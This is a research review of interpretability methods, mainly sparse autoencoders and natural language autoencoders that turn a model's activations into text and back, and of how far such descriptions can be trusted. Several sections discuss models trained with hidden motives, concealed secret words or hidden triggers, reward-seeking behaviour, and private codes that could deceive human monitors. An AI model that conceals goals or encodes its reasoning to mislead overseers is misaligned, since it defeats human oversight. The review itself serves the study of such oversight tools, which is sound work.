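Tigges and colleagues' AI agents struggled to describe the weaker neuron activations. These activations may be hard to put into words, or the agents may not have been good enough. Any failed attempt to describe what an SAE leaves out has the same two possible explanations.

A good description shows that something can be described, but a failure to find one is informative only if the method would probably have found a description that existed. Suppose researchers can describe 90% of ordinary latents but only 10% of the directions they find in the reconstruction error. Those directions might have no short description, but they are also weaker and may be mixtures of several features. A better test would add features with known descriptions to the activations, make them as weak and rare as the rest of the error, and check how many the method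 recovers. If it recovered most of them and almost nothing else, its failures would be somewhat informative. Even then, the test could not show whether the failures were due to a missing word, a description that is too long, or the lack of any short description.

### Patterns in random directions

People can also find a description where there is nothing special to describe. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers picked one of these numbers (a neuron), found the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and had two annotators judge whether the sentences had something in common. They repeated this with random directions and with sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

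| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions did as well as neurons because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same region, so they resemble each other whether or not the network uses that direction. The annotators were also somewhat generous, since at least one saw a pattern in 52% of the randomly drawn sets of sentences.

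The patterns changed with the dataset too. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

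As further safeguards, later evaluations usually test a description on examples the describer has not seen, and the better ones run the same test on a random control, such as a frozen random dictionary.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, builds the control into the score. A reader uses some evidence, such as a description of an activation, to rank a true account above several false ones. The reader then does the same with evidence shuffled between cases, and the result is

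gain = (score with real evidence − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

If the reader scores 0.7 with the real evidence and 0.4 with shuffled evidence, the gain is 50%. The score of 0.4 reflects what the reader could guess from the accounts alone.

### Descriptions that predict behavior

A description can pass these tests and still be wrong about what the network is doing. A latent labeled "French" might respond to accented letters instead. The label would predict the latent's activity well on a mixture of French and English, but badly once Portuguese was added. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the stronger test is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

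Their example comes from Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the circuit diagram had a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" feature had accompanied the answer without helping to produce it, the replacement should not have changed the answer in this way.

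Shi and colleagues use a similar distinction to grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest-level claim is that a feature is present in the activation, and the highest is that it explains part of the network's computation. For claims near the top, they require an intervention that produces a measured change in behavior, because people can describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it.

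### How often circuit diagrams satisfy researchers

In the same 2025 work, Anthropic's researchers reported that their circuit diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is one of the few direct estimates of how often people can follow a large model's computation, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged their own success. They may have failed on the others because too much influence ran through error nodes, because the diagrams left out how attention works, or because there was too much to read.

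People who understand a quarter of prompts can also understand much more than a quarter of the computation. Suppose an explanation has five essential steps, and people can describe each with a probability of 76%, independently of the others. They would understand all five on only 0.76⁵ ≈ 25% of prompts, although they could describe about three quarters of the steps.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports later success rates, judged by a fixed standard instead of the researchers' satisfaction. AI agents had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents that could translate the model's activations into text succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had created the motive. Without the translations, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. These figures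 do not show that explanations have become rarer since 2025, because they also depend on the agents' skill and because finding one planted motive is a different task from explaining an ordinary prompt.

### Turning activations into text and back

The translations came from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are the most direct test so far of how much of an activation words can carry. An NLA is like an SAE with a written description in place of the list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation x in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation R(z).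 It has the same layers as the original model up to the one under study, followed by a linear map. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − R(z)‖²

after scaling all activations to length 1.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, because a model never normally receives a later layer's activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guessed which features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this step, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

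In the main stage, the two copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately from its description, whether or not the description is true. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start.

The variance explained rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, kitft, in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card of the released NLA, gives 75% on the training data. The NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained on a fifth as many documents, reached 70%. That work also gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6:

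| Model | Variance explained through text |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 | between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer documents | 70% |

These percentages are a lower bound on how much of an activation text can convey, because a better-trained pair of models might convey more. The text leaves 20% to 40% unexplained, which is similar to or somewhat more than SAEs typically leave, but the two aren't directly comparable because the activations were scaled to the same length.

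### Quotations and private codes

The bound applies to text that a language model reads, and people might get much less out of the same text. The reconstructor contains the layers that computed the activation, so if the verbalizer quoted the prompt, the reconstructor could compute the activation again and score highly without a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quotations, but they point out that the verbalizer cannot quote everything, because many of the original texts are longer than the descriptions. Quoting part of a text may be enough for a high score, though. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each guess, which is about the final token, explained 67% of the variance, compared with 70% for the full version.

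However, quotation doesn't explain everything in the descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of each of four models, one fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All the versions received the same text, and the verbalizers had not been trained on any of them, but the descriptions still contained that version's secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions.

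The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. If the verbalizer always swapped "cat" and "dog", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the score would not change, but the text would mislead human readers. Denamganaï proves this in general, so no reconstruction score can show that the words have their usual meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes in word order or phrasing, but a code that consistently swapped "cat" and "dog" might survive translation. The score fell substantially when they condensed the text to a few sentences or removed its contradictions. These edits also remove information, so the loss is not clear evidence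 of a code, but it does mean that part of the score depends on text that people would find hard to follow.

A consistent swap should fail with a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used this test on small NLAs for template stories whose true contents were known. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. With an independent reconstructor, the share of this wording that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements continued to matter. In larger released NLAs, Denamganaï found signs of a private code for Gemma-3-12B but not for Qwen2.5-7B. Private codes are therefore possible, but they do not seem to explain most of the score in large models.

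### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

False statements are a bigger problem. When an AI judge compared the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims with the original text, it rated 64% of the claims about general themes plausible, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes that recur over several tokens and check important findings with other methods.

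*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much an NLA's score depends on its descriptions being true. It compared a Qwen NLA that had a normal warm start with one whose warm start used deliberately false guesses written by Claude. After the main training stage, the first NLA explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second one's were plausible. The main stage had made the normal NLA less truthful, since 21% of its claims were plausible just after the warm start. False descriptions may work because they still quote the final token correctly, or because they are wrong in consistent ways that the reconstructor can decode.

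Some claims do matter to the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Dingeto tested the Qwen NLA by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims had a detectable effect, but the test misses many claims that matter. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, and if the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be about 7%. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic, so many false details may be made up because the activation does not contain the specific facts.

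A false claim can still carry information. For example, "a text about a medieval king" is false of a text about a medieval queen but conveys most of the topic. However, the 60% to 80% explained through text overstates how much of the activation people can describe, and nobody can say by how much without counting only what readers correctly understand.

### Whether the descriptions predict behavior

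Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the descriptions could change the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of how the model would be graded made the model more likely to obey the user instead of pursuing the reward.

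These results show that the descriptions can identify parts of the activation that affect behavior. Šekrst and Geld object that the results do not establish which description is correct. The altered part might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain answers, and each would respond to the edit in the same way. Telling them apart would require situations in which they would lead to different behavior.

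Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a reader reject false accounts of a conversation. They helped readers identify which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, an AI judge's gain fell to 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% from reading the conversation itself. The NLAs' descriptions conveyed the topic but few of the details, which fits Dingeto's results.

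### What the missing share shows

The 20% to 40% of variance that the NLAs miss could include things that words cannot express, but there are several more ordinary explanations. One is that words are poor at conveying exact quantities. Suppose an activation is a sum of rare, independent features, and a description correctly names every feature present but not its strength. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best reconstruction leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones, it leaves 50%.

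The verbalizer may also omit information that would be easy to put into words. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to see whether the hint caused their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it did. The verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, though they could have done so in one sentence.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give three reasons why an NLA might leave information out: the activation may not contain it, including it may not improve the reconstruction enough to be rewarded, or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet. They suspect the first reason in their test with hints on Qwen3-8B, because neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results. Denamganaï used a probe to find the information in two other models, so the explanation may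 differ between models or tests. The second reason has clearer support. As training continued, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period and the methods behind mathematical answers, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

A different limit is that the verbalizer is a copy of the model, and some information may be in a form that the model cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot report but that other techniques can detect. People could describe such a trigger perfectly well once they had found it. In other cases, NLAs go beyond what the model reports when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging an author's age, an author's native language or a book's period from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. (The verbalizer might have made some of these inferences itself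 instead of finding them in the activation.)

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) puts the J-space at less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. It may still be possible to put the rest into words, because the J-space covers what the model is ready to say, and the basic method finds only concepts that a single token can name. An NLA can also describe the grammar, genre or format of a text, which the model may use without being about to mention it.

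These results don't directly measure the dark matter of SAEs, because the NLAs describe whole activations. Suppose that an SAE and an NLA each miss 25% of the variance. The text could carry everything the SAE leaves out or none of it, depending on whether they miss different parts or the same part. To find out, researchers could run both on the same activations and measure how much of the SAE's error they can predict from R(z), with shuffled descriptions as a control. If they could predict much of it, that would show that much of the error can pass through text. They could then use the test with an independent reconstructor to check whether the words mean what they appear to mean.
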